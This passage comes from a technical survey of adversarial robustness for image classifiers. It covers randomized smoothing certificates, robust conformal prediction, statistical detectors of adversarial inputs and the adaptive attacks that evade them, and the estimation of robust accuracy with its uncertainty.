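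| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.81σ, which is 0.46 for the first row and 0.95 for the second. They do not show that an attack would succeed at those radii.

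An analyst might want a small σ for images near a decision boundary and a large one elsewhere. But if σ depends on the input, an attacker can change σ by changing the input, and the Neyman-Pearson argument above holds only if the variance is the same before and after the attack. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that certificates remain valid if σ is constant within each certified region, and reports good accuracy at both small and large radii.

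### Saving draws

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 draws each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Most of these draws are unnecessary if the analyst only wants to know whether one fixed radius holds. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to return the selected class with probability p ≥ Φ(2) ≈ 97.7% under the noise. If half of the first hundred draws disagree with the selected class, p is almost certainly below this threshold, and the analyst can stop without taking the remaining 99,900.

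Computing a new Clopper-Pearson bound after every draw and stopping when it looks good raises the error rate. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) controls this by sampling in a few stages and dividing the error level among them. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every draw and bound the probability that any of these intervals misses p.

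One of his constructions is a betting game. To test whether p equals a value p₀, a gambler starts with wealth 1 and bets on each draw at odds that are fair if p = p₀. If q is the gambler's current estimate of p, wealth is multiplied by q/p₀ when the selected class appears and by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) when it doesn't. If p = p₀, the expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 0.001. The analyst can therefore reject p₀ as soon as wealth reaches 1,000. For p₀ = 97.7%, rejection takes about 460 draws if the selected class appears every time.

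The table shows the average number of draws needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image has a given certified radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sampling | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Confidence sequence from betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

Voráček also improves the fixed-sample bound. Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative because a count can take only finitely many values. Adding one uniform random number to the calculation gives exactly the stated coverage, and no other valid interval excludes wrong values more often. The randomization helps most when nearly all draws agree.

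Another saving comes from the runner-up class. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) assumes that every other draw went to a single rival. If the runner-up has probability p′, the full formula is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p')\big).$$

With p = 0.6 and p′ = 0.1, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ. To certify this larger radius, the analyst needs an upper bound on every rival class's probability, and a Bonferroni correction over the 1,000 ImageNet classes widens all the intervals. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the correction to the equivalent of three to five classes.

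Other methods avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propagates the noise through a local linear approximation of the network and reports certificates nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Such a method must also control its approximation error, which is absent when the analyst samples from the network itself.

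### Denoising with diffusion models

One can remove the noise from noisy images and pass the result to an ordinary classifier, instead of training a classifier on noisy images. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form another c. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) trained denoisers for this purpose and raised the certified accuracy of a standard ImageNet network at radius 0.5 from 4% to 31% without access to its parameters.

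*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the special denoiser with a published diffusion model. Such a model learns to recover an image x from √a·x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a, for a range of values of a. The analyst picks the a for which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a, and runs the model once. Running it step by step, as in image generation, takes hundreds of passes and gave worse accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds noise and can only destroy information about the original.

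The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best of the other methods before 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion method does clearly better at small radii but worse at radius 3. The number of draws may explain part of the shortfall at radius 3. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 draws per ImageNet image, so certifying a radius of 3σ requires that no more than 3 draws be classified differently from the rest. With 100,000 draws, the limit would be about 100. The classifier, which had 305 million parameters and extra training data, also contributed to the large gain at small radii.

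Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make denoising faster and better at large radii. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one multi-step diffusion method needs 52 minutes to compute a single ImageNet certificate with 10,000 draws. The paper's own network learns similar internal representations for images at neighbouring noise levels, then classifies a noisy image in one pass. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was higher than that of the 2022 method by 5.3 points on average and by up to 11.6 points at larger radii, with 85 times less computation. These gains cannot be added to the 71.1% above, because the comparison reran the 2022 method with a smaller classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones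 that the classifier learned from.

### The barrier for ℓ∞ attacks

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, whereas most leaderboard results for adversarial training concern ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d, so dividing the certified ℓ2 radius by √d gives a valid ℓ∞ certificate. Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. No classifier in the table of noise levels above certifies more than 14% of images even at the smaller radius of 1.5. Adversarially trained networks reach about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, but this accuracy is not certified.

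Other noise distributions suit other norms. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists earlier certified accuracies of 69.8% with uniform noise and 60.4% with Laplace noise at radius 0.5. At radius 3, the figures are 29.2% and 7.1%, respectively.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove that none can avoid the dependence on d. Suppose smoothing must protect every possible base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a gap s. Then no test may distinguish the noise from a shifted copy of it too well: the total variation distance between them must be at most s for every shift in the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, this forces the average variance per pixel value to be at least

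$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s^2}.$$

The variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, while the range of each value stays fixed. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent across pixels and finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d.

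The constant in this bound is too small to rule out useful certificates at common image sizes. With ε = 8/255, d = 3,072 and s = 0.5, the bound requires a standard deviation of only 0.09 per pixel value, which leaves a picture easy to recognise. Gaussian smoothing needs 2.6 for the same guarantee with two classes. The theorem establishes how the required noise grows with dimension, but at any particular size there is a wide gap between the bound and the noise that Gaussian smoothing needs. The theorem also covers only certificates that hold for every base classifier, so the bound need not hold for a method that uses knowledge of the network.

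### Deterministic verification

Deterministic verifiers do use such knowledge. Exact verifiers encode the network as constraints and determine whether an adversarial example exists within the radius. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact verifier had been shown to scale beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative verifiers compute an outer bound on what each layer can produce from the perturbed inputs. They handle larger networks but may fail to certify a robust input.

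A third approach limits how fast the scores can change. If the score vector changes by at most L times the ℓ2 length of the input change, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L times that length. The predicted class therefore cannot change within a radius equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. This certificate takes one forward pass and has no sampling error. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, points out that nearly every standard network without attention layers has a finite L. It is hard to know L and keep it small without making the network useless. Multiplying the bounds for the separate layers gives a valid bound on L, but often a very loose one. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input change is doubled by all ten.

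One remedy is to build every layer so that it cannot increase distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do this in *LipNeXt* with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length, and train networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 1, they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind. An analyst who can choose the architecture may therefore prefer a deterministic certificate, while smoothing remains useful for an existing classifier that the analyst can only query.

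### Prediction sets that keep their coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The split version uses a score S(x, y) that is large when label y fits input x badly, for example one minus the model's probability for y. The analyst computes the scores of n held-out examples with their true labels and sets a threshold τ at the ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most τ. If the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

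An attacker who perturbs only the new input breaks the exchangeability. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) finds that the coverage of ordinary conformal sets breaks down under projected gradient descent. Smoothing can restore it because the Neyman-Pearson bound applies to the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, and not only to class probabilities. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes the original method, which Gendler and colleagues introduced. They average the score over Gaussian noise and transform it:

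$$\tilde S(x,y)=\Phi^{-1}\big(E\,S(x+\sigma u,y)\big).$$

An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can raise this score by at most ε/σ. The analyst calibrates a threshold τ for the score on clean data, then raises the threshold to τ + ε/σ. If the true label is in the clean input's set at threshold τ, it is also in the attacked input's set at the raised threshold, so coverage stays at 90% or more.

The sets can grow quickly. Suppose calibration admits labels with a smoothed probability of at least 10%, and σ = 0.25. Suppose also that an image has ten possible labels, with smoothed probabilities of 80%, 12%, 5% and 2% for the first four and 0.17% for each of the other six.

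| ℓ2 radius ε | Added to the threshold | Smallest probability admitted | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 2 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.1% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05% | 10 |

At radius 0.5, the set contains every label, so its coverage is perfect but it is useless. This also happens in experiments. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested three conformal methods, including that of Gendler and colleagues, on ordinary classifiers under strong attacks. All three had good coverage, but their sets contained nearly every label. The paper argues for adversarial training first, because no threshold can make up for a classifier whose scores carry no information under attack.

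Several methods reduce the growth in prediction set size. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yan and colleagues (2024) obtained much smaller sets by transforming the scores after training or by training the classifier to produce smaller sets. The transformation depends on a separate holdout sample, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) finds that the method returns every label when that sample is unlucky. The latter paper instead bounds the scores with a deterministic verifier, which also covers ℓ∞ attacks. However, its ℓ∞ experiment on CIFAR-10 used a radius of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255.

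*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their mean, which gives a tighter bound and smaller sets. The method still needs many noisy copies of each input. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one, because it certifies the coverage of the whole procedure instead of the score of each label. If the procedure covers the true label with probability q on clean inputs with added noise, its coverage under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ). For ε/σ = 0.5, the analyst would calibrate to 96.3% coverage to keep at least 90% under attack.

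All these guarantees are marginal: they hold on average over inputs. A method with 90% coverage overall may cover some groups of inputs much less often, and an attacker who can choose which inputs to submit would pick from those groups. An attacker could also try to make the prediction sets too large to act on, for example, which a coverage guarantee does not prevent.

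## Detecting and cleaning adversarial inputs

A defender can refuse to classify inputs that look manipulated, or try to undo the manipulation first, instead of making the classifier robust. Deciding whether to refuse is a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that an input, or a batch of inputs, comes from the distribution of unaltered data. The analyst picks a statistic, computes it on held-out clean data, and sets the threshold so that a small share of clean inputs, such as 1%, fall beyond it. That share is the false-positive rate, and the share of attacks beyond the threshold is the detection rate, or power. The analyst can set the false-positive rate using clean data alone, but the detection rate depends on the attack.

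### Tests on a batch

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a batch of suspicious inputs has the same distribution as the training data. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E\,k(X,X')+E\,k(Z,Z')-2\,E\,k(X,Z).$$

Here X and X′ are independent clean inputs, Z and Z′ are independent draws from the suspicious source, and k is a Gaussian kernel, which is near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for distant ones. The MMD is zero if the two distributions are equal. The group estimated the MMD's null distribution from 10,000 bootstrap samples and rejected equality when the p-value was below 0.05.

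On MNIST, 50 images altered by the fast gradient sign method at radius 0.275 were enough for the test to reject in all 200 repetitions. An attack that changes about 16 pixels required 100 images. A single-pixel attack on a decision tree went undetected even with 500 images.

Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from clean data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. This is true within each true class, but the defender doesn't know the true classes. In the earlier model with 10,000 weak features, an attack of radius 0.06 gives positive inputs exactly the distribution of clean negative inputs, and vice versa. If the classes are equally common and the attacker alters every input, the altered data as a whole are distributed exactly like clean data. No test on the inputs can then detect the attack, however large the batch,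 even though the classifier gets almost every label wrong.

On real images, whether the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test detects adversarial examples has depended on how it is used. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that the test failed to detect their attack with 100 MNIST images, and with all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, attribute such failures to how earlier work used the test. They replace the Gaussian kernel with one based on a deep network, choose it to maximise the test's power, and use a wild bootstrap because adversarial examples may not be independent of one another. With these changes, the test detects the difference between clean and adversarial images.

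When a batch test rejects, it does not identify which inputs were altered, and it loses power quickly when attacks are rare. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, the MMD shrinks by the factor η, and the required batch size grows roughly as 1/η². A test that can detect an attack with a batch of 50 when every input is adversarial would need a batch of about 20,000 if only one input in 20 were.

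### Tests on a single input

Most tests on single inputs use the network's internal features, because raw pixel distances between images are a poor measure of how much their content differs. Let h(x) be the output of a hidden layer.

**Kernel density.** Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimate the density of h(x) among the n training inputs x_i that belong to the predicted class:

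$$\mathrm{KD}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\exp\big(-\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert_2^2/b^2\big),$$

where b is the bandwidth and h is the last hidden layer. (Wiyatno and colleagues describe a version that uses the logits.) The null hypothesis is that h(x) comes from the same density as the clean inputs of that class, and the detector flags x if KD(x) is below a threshold. The threshold can be a low quantile of the clean scores. Li and colleagues describe a version that fits a logistic regression to the scores of clean and adversarial examples, which makes the cutoff depend on the attack that produced those examples.

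Feinman and colleagues also proposed a test for inputs near a decision boundary, where the density is less useful. The test randomly switches off units in the network, repeats the prediction, and flags inputs whose predictions vary a lot.

**Local intrinsic dimension.** Let r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances from h(x) to its k nearest clean neighbours. If the data fill m dimensions evenly around h(x), the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^m, and

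$$\hat m(x)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

estimates m. Distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an estimate of 3.3, while 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 19. A point that an attack has pushed away from the data is almost equally far from all its neighbours, so its estimate is high. Under the null hypothesis, the estimate has the same distribution as at clean inputs. Xingjun Ma and colleagues (2018) computed it at several layers and combined the results by logistic regression, fitted to examples of both kinds.

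**Mahalanobis distance.** Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) model h(x) as Gaussian within each class k, with mean μ_k and a common covariance matrix Σ. The statistic is the squared distance to the nearest class,

$$M(x)=\min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_k).$$

The null hypothesis is that h(x) comes from one of these Gaussians. With two features, the squared distance to the correct mean would then have a χ² distribution with two degrees of freedom, so it would exceed 9.21 for 1% of clean inputs. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so an analyst should set the threshold using held-out data. Lee and colleagues again used logistic regression on the scores.

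**The odds test.** Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to the input and measure how the logits change. They observed that ordinary attacks find points surrounded by the original class, so noise tends to move the logits back towards that class. For a predicted class y and a rival z, let

$$g_{y,z}(x,u)=\big[f_z(x+u)-f_y(x+u)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big],$$

where u is the noise. The test standardises this change by its mean and standard deviation on clean training data of class y, then averages over many draws of u. The null hypothesis is that the average behaves as it does for clean inputs of class y. The detector flags x if the average exceeds the threshold τ_{y,z} for any rival z. With ten classes there are nine comparisons, so setting each threshold at 1% separately could produce up to 9% false alarms. Roth and colleagues choose thresholds that limit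 the false-positive rate to about 1% while detecting as many attacks as possible. On CIFAR-10, their best result was detection of 99.1% of projected gradient attacks with 0.2% false positives.

**Joint tests across layers.** Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues (2020) pool evidence from several layers to test the null hypothesis that the features at every layer look like those of clean inputs. Fisher's method is a familiar way to pool p-values. Suppose three layers give p-values of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05, none significant at the 1% level. Fisher's statistic, −2 times the sum of their logarithms, is 18.1, which gives a pooled p-value of 0.006 under a χ² distribution with six degrees of freedom. This calculation assumes that the layers are independent, but each layer is computed from the one before, so the analyst has to calibrate the pooled statistic on clean data.

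### How many alarms are real

Li and colleagues compared four of these detectors. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The area under the curve is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean input.

| Attack | Detector | Area under the curve | Detected at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Kernel density | 0.945 | 6.8% | 46.4% | 91.1% |
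| Carlini-Wagner | Local intrinsic dimension | 0.947 | 22.0% | 66.8% | 85.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Odds test | 0.955 | 59.1% | 83.9% | 90.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Joint test across layers | 0.968 | 30.9% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| Projected gradient | Kernel density | 0.791 | 1.8% | 14.8% | 28.5% |
| Projected gradient | Local intrinsic dimension | 0.777 | 9.3% | 31.7% | 44.8% |
| Projected gradient | Odds test | 0.963 | 5.9% | 81.9% | 99.9% |
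| Projected gradient | Joint test across layers | 0.962 | 19.1% | 78.9% | 99.9% |

Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, kernel density detection has an area under the ROC curve of 0.945 but detects only 6.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The area averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including those too high for practical use.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs and one in 1,000 is an attack. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, kernel density flags 68 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only 0.7% of its alarms are real. Allowing 5% or 10% false positives raises that share only to 0.9%. At a 1% false positive rate, 5.6% of the odds test's alarms are real, and even a detector that caught every attack would reach only 9.1%.

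A detector that finds 6.8% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of 0.007% for half its alarms to be real. Such a low rate is difficult to estimate because 10,000 clean images would be expected to produce fewer than one false positive, and seeing about ten would take roughly 150,000 images. A stricter threshold would also lower the detection rate.

The rates in the table depend on how the samples were selected. Before computing them, Li and colleagues removed all samples that the model classified correctly. They presumably mean failed attacks, which a defender has less need to catch. If they also removed correctly classified clean images, the false-positive rates would cover only the misclassified ones, which are a small and unusual part of the clean data.

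### Attackers who know about the test

In the comparison above, the attacks were aimed at the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can treat it as a second constraint and search for an input that gets a wrong label and also passes the test. Carlini and Wagner did this for ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. For kernel density, they added a penalty to their usual objective:

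$$c\,\max\{-\log \mathrm{KD}(x')-a,\,0\},$$

where c is the weight that the objective already puts on changing the label and a is the median of −log KD over the training set. The penalty disappears once x′ has a higher density than half the training images. On MNIST, this raised the average ℓ2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes.

On CIFAR-10 the attack needed no penalty, because 80% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples already had a higher density than the original images. This is hard to reconcile with the area of 0.945 that Li and colleagues report for the same detector, dataset and attack. Differences in the network, the bandwidth or the attack settings may explain it. If so, a good result in one setup is weak evidence that the detector will work in another.

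Detectors that learn from examples of attacks fared no better. Grosse and colleagues had trained a network with an extra class for adversarial inputs. It caught 98.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, with only 10% more distortion. To attack a detector that is a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, which has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary targeted attack on this function fools the classifier and evades the detector.

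Another detector flagged images with unusually large values on the last principal components. This worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always zero and attacks change them. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

The odds test came later and initially seemed to withstand such an attacker. Roth and colleagues computed perturbations that work on average under noise, and the test still detected 71.4% of them on one network, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, used a better objective. They averaged the logits of each class's clean images, with and without noise, and searched for perturbations that reproduce both averages for the target class. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected 99.9% of adversarial examples from a standard attack and 2.2% from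 this one.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence. They trained a detector on the new examples, attacked it, retrained it on the results, and repeated this for 25 rounds. The final detector found 83.1% of the earlier mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those made specifically against it. At the same threshold it flagged 5% of clean images, so it was less likely to flag these adversarial examples than real images. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites another full-access attack that broke the odds test. The attack's inventors blamed the test's failure on the mistaken belief that a test for some adversarial examples will work for all.

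Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object that an attacker is less likely to have full knowledge of the detector than of the classifier. They also note that a stronger attack may be easier to detect. But keeping the detector secret gave little protection in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. Attacks computed on a copy of the extra-class network, trained on separate data, fooled the original 98% of the time. To attack the kernel density detector on MNIST, an attacker needed only the 5% of the training data that the defender had not used.

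### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

These failures might mean only that nobody has yet found the right statistic. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to doubt that. Call a detector robust at x with radius ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. From such a detector one can build a classifier that is robust at x with radius ε/2. For a possibly altered input x̂:

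1. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If not, search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂ and return that input's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. The search for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts must succeed, because x is one. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct. The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

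Conversely, a classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 can be turned into a detector that works at radius ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label everywhere within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moved x by ε and got a wrong label accepted, the midpoint would also have that wrong label. This is impossible because the midpoint is within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is correct.

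In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the detector built from sign(x) with radius 0.5 rejects inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. It is robust at radius 1 with probability 69.1%, compared with 50% for sign(x) without rejection, but it rejects 24.2% of clean inputs. No detector can exceed 69.1% at radius 1, because one that did would imply a classifier with an adversarial risk below 30.9% at radius 0.5, which the optimal transport argument rules out.

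The construction must search for an input that the detector accepts, which is an intractable non-convex problem for a neural network, so a good detector does not provide a usable robust classifier. But the construction needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data has limited robust classifiers more than lack of computation, and that nobody knows how to gain robustness from slow computation at prediction time. A detector's claimed accuracy at radius ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same accuracy for a classifier at ε/2.

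Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. The table shows the five detectors whose statistics appear above.

| Detector | Dataset and radius ε | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST, ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
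| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Joint test across layers | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

Some of these claims remain implausible despite progress since 2021. The best CIFAR-10 networks reach about 75% at 8/255, so 81% at 10/255 would still be a large advance. The joint test's claim on MNIST is impossible because its radius of 8.9 exceeds the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class.

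The check can cast doubt on a detector's claimed robustness but can't confirm it. The odds test passed the check even though Hosseini and colleagues had already broken that test. Results for certified methods, whose robustness is proved, agree closely with the theory. One classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and the comparable detector reaches 37% at 8/255.

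### Cleaning inputs with a generative model

Cleaning methods try to move an altered input back to the set of realistic ones before classifying it. The simplest method is projection onto a linear subspace. If the perturbation points in a random direction in 3,072-dimensional space, projecting onto a 31-dimensional subspace removes about 90% of its length. But an attacker who knows the subspace can choose a perturbation inside it, which the projection leaves unchanged. Carlini and Wagner tested this defence with principal components on MNIST and found that a convolutional network that classified projected images was no more robust than one that classified the originals.

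Generative models replace the subspace with a curved set learned from clean data. MagNet, by Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen (2017), uses auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and picks one at random for each input. Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues (2018), uses a generator G that turns a short random vector z into an image. It searches for

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2$$

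and classifies G(z*) instead of x.

Even an exact projection onto the model's set can double the perturbation. If the clean input is in the set and the attacker moves it by ε, the nearest point of the set is at most ε from the altered input, and so at most 2ε from the original. Carlini and Wagner reported later in 2017 that MagNet was not robust.

The ER-Classifier compresses the input to a few dimensions with an encoder and classifies the result with a second network, without generating a clean image. During training, a discriminator pushes the distribution of the compressed inputs towards a chosen prior, in the hope that small perturbations do not survive the compression. Li, who led the work on the ER-Classifier, and colleagues compared it with other defences. It had the best accuracy when there was no attack, but TRADES and randomized smoothing did better under projected gradient attacks.

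Diffusion purification, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022 as DiffPure, adds Gaussian noise to the input and then runs a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The noise can't fully hide an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, though the method is usually explained that way. Such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which is seven times the noise's standard deviation at σ = 0.25. A likelihood ratio test given both candidate images could still tell the noisy altered image from the noisy original with an error rate of about 0.02%. Any protection must therefore come from the denoiser's tendency to produce typical images, which an attacker can study.

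DiffPure's reported accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius was initially about 71%, similar to that of the best adversarially trained networks. Its many random denoising steps make gradients noisy and computationally demanding. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim averaged gradients over repeated noise draws and computed them through a shortened denoising process, which lowered the accuracy to around 50%. *DiffBreak* (2024), by Andre Kassis and colleagues, traced part of the remaining robustness to errors in how earlier attacks computed these gradients, and reported further large drops in accuracy after correcting them.

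## Estimating robust accuracy and its uncertainty

DiffPure's measured accuracy fell because researchers improved the attack, so the original figure of about 71% was too high. A confidence interval would not have revealed this, because it would have been centred on 71%.

A measured robust accuracy contains two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from testing on a finite set of images. It can go in either direction and shrinks as the test set grows. Search error comes from adversarial examples that the attack misses. It always biases the estimate upward, and adding test images does not reduce it.

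Let A be the true robust accuracy, 1 − R_ε(c). Let A_n be the share of n test images that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball, and Â the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. Then

$$\hat A - A=\underbrace{(\hat A-A_n)}_{\text{search error, never negative}}+\underbrace{(A_n-A)}_{\text{sampling error, mean zero}} .$$

Search error can be far larger than sampling error. The CIFAR-10 network of Li and colleagues had an accuracy of 47.61% under a one-step attack at radius 0.03, and the usual 95% interval around that figure is about one percentage point either way. The iterated attack reduced accuracy to 0.01%, so the search error of the one-step figure is at least 47.6 points.

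### Intervals for sampling error

If the test images are a random sample, the approximate 95% interval for a measured accuracy p is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

After 500 iterations of Square Attack, the same network still classified 163 of 300 randomly chosen images correctly, or 54.33%. The standard error is 2.9 points, so the 95% interval extends 5.6 points either way, from 48.7% to 60.0%. For an accuracy of 70% on 10,000 images, the interval extends only 0.9 points either way. Halving an interval takes four times as many images, which is a problem for attacks that need thousands of queries per image.

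Both intervals describe accuracy under one particular attack and budget. The interval from 48.7% to 60.0% estimates the network's accuracy against 500 iterations of Square Attack on all images of this kind. It does not estimate how many of those images have an adversarial example.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For accuracy under the iterated attack, which one image in 10,000 survived, it gives 0.01% plus or minus 0.02%, a range that includes negative accuracies. Wilson's interval, which inverts the score test for a proportion, gives 0.002% to 0.057%.

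### Bounding the search error

A valid certificate never covers an image that has an adversarial example. Apart from sampling error, true robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, provided both refer to the same classifier, norm and radius.

For one MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, 93.32% of images were certified robust and 93.96% withstood attack, so the search error was at most 0.64 percentage points. To include sampling error, an analyst can form an interval for robust accuracy from the lower confidence limit of the certified share and the upper confidence limit of the share that withstood attack. If both shares come from all 10,000 test images, the interval is 92.8% to 94.4%, with at least 95% confidence.

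Few models allow such a narrow range. Without a certificate, the lower bound on a network's robust accuracy is zero. Randomized smoothing certifies only the smoothed classifier, so an attack on the original network doesn't give the matching upper bound.

### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. Let n₁ be the number of images that only model 1 classifies correctly under attack, and n₂ the number that only model 2 does. The difference in accuracy is (n₁ − n₂)/n, with standard error

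$$\frac1n\sqrt{n_1+n_2-\frac{(n_1-n_2)^2}{n}} .$$

Images on which both models succeed or both fail add nothing to the difference. McNemar's test uses the same two counts.

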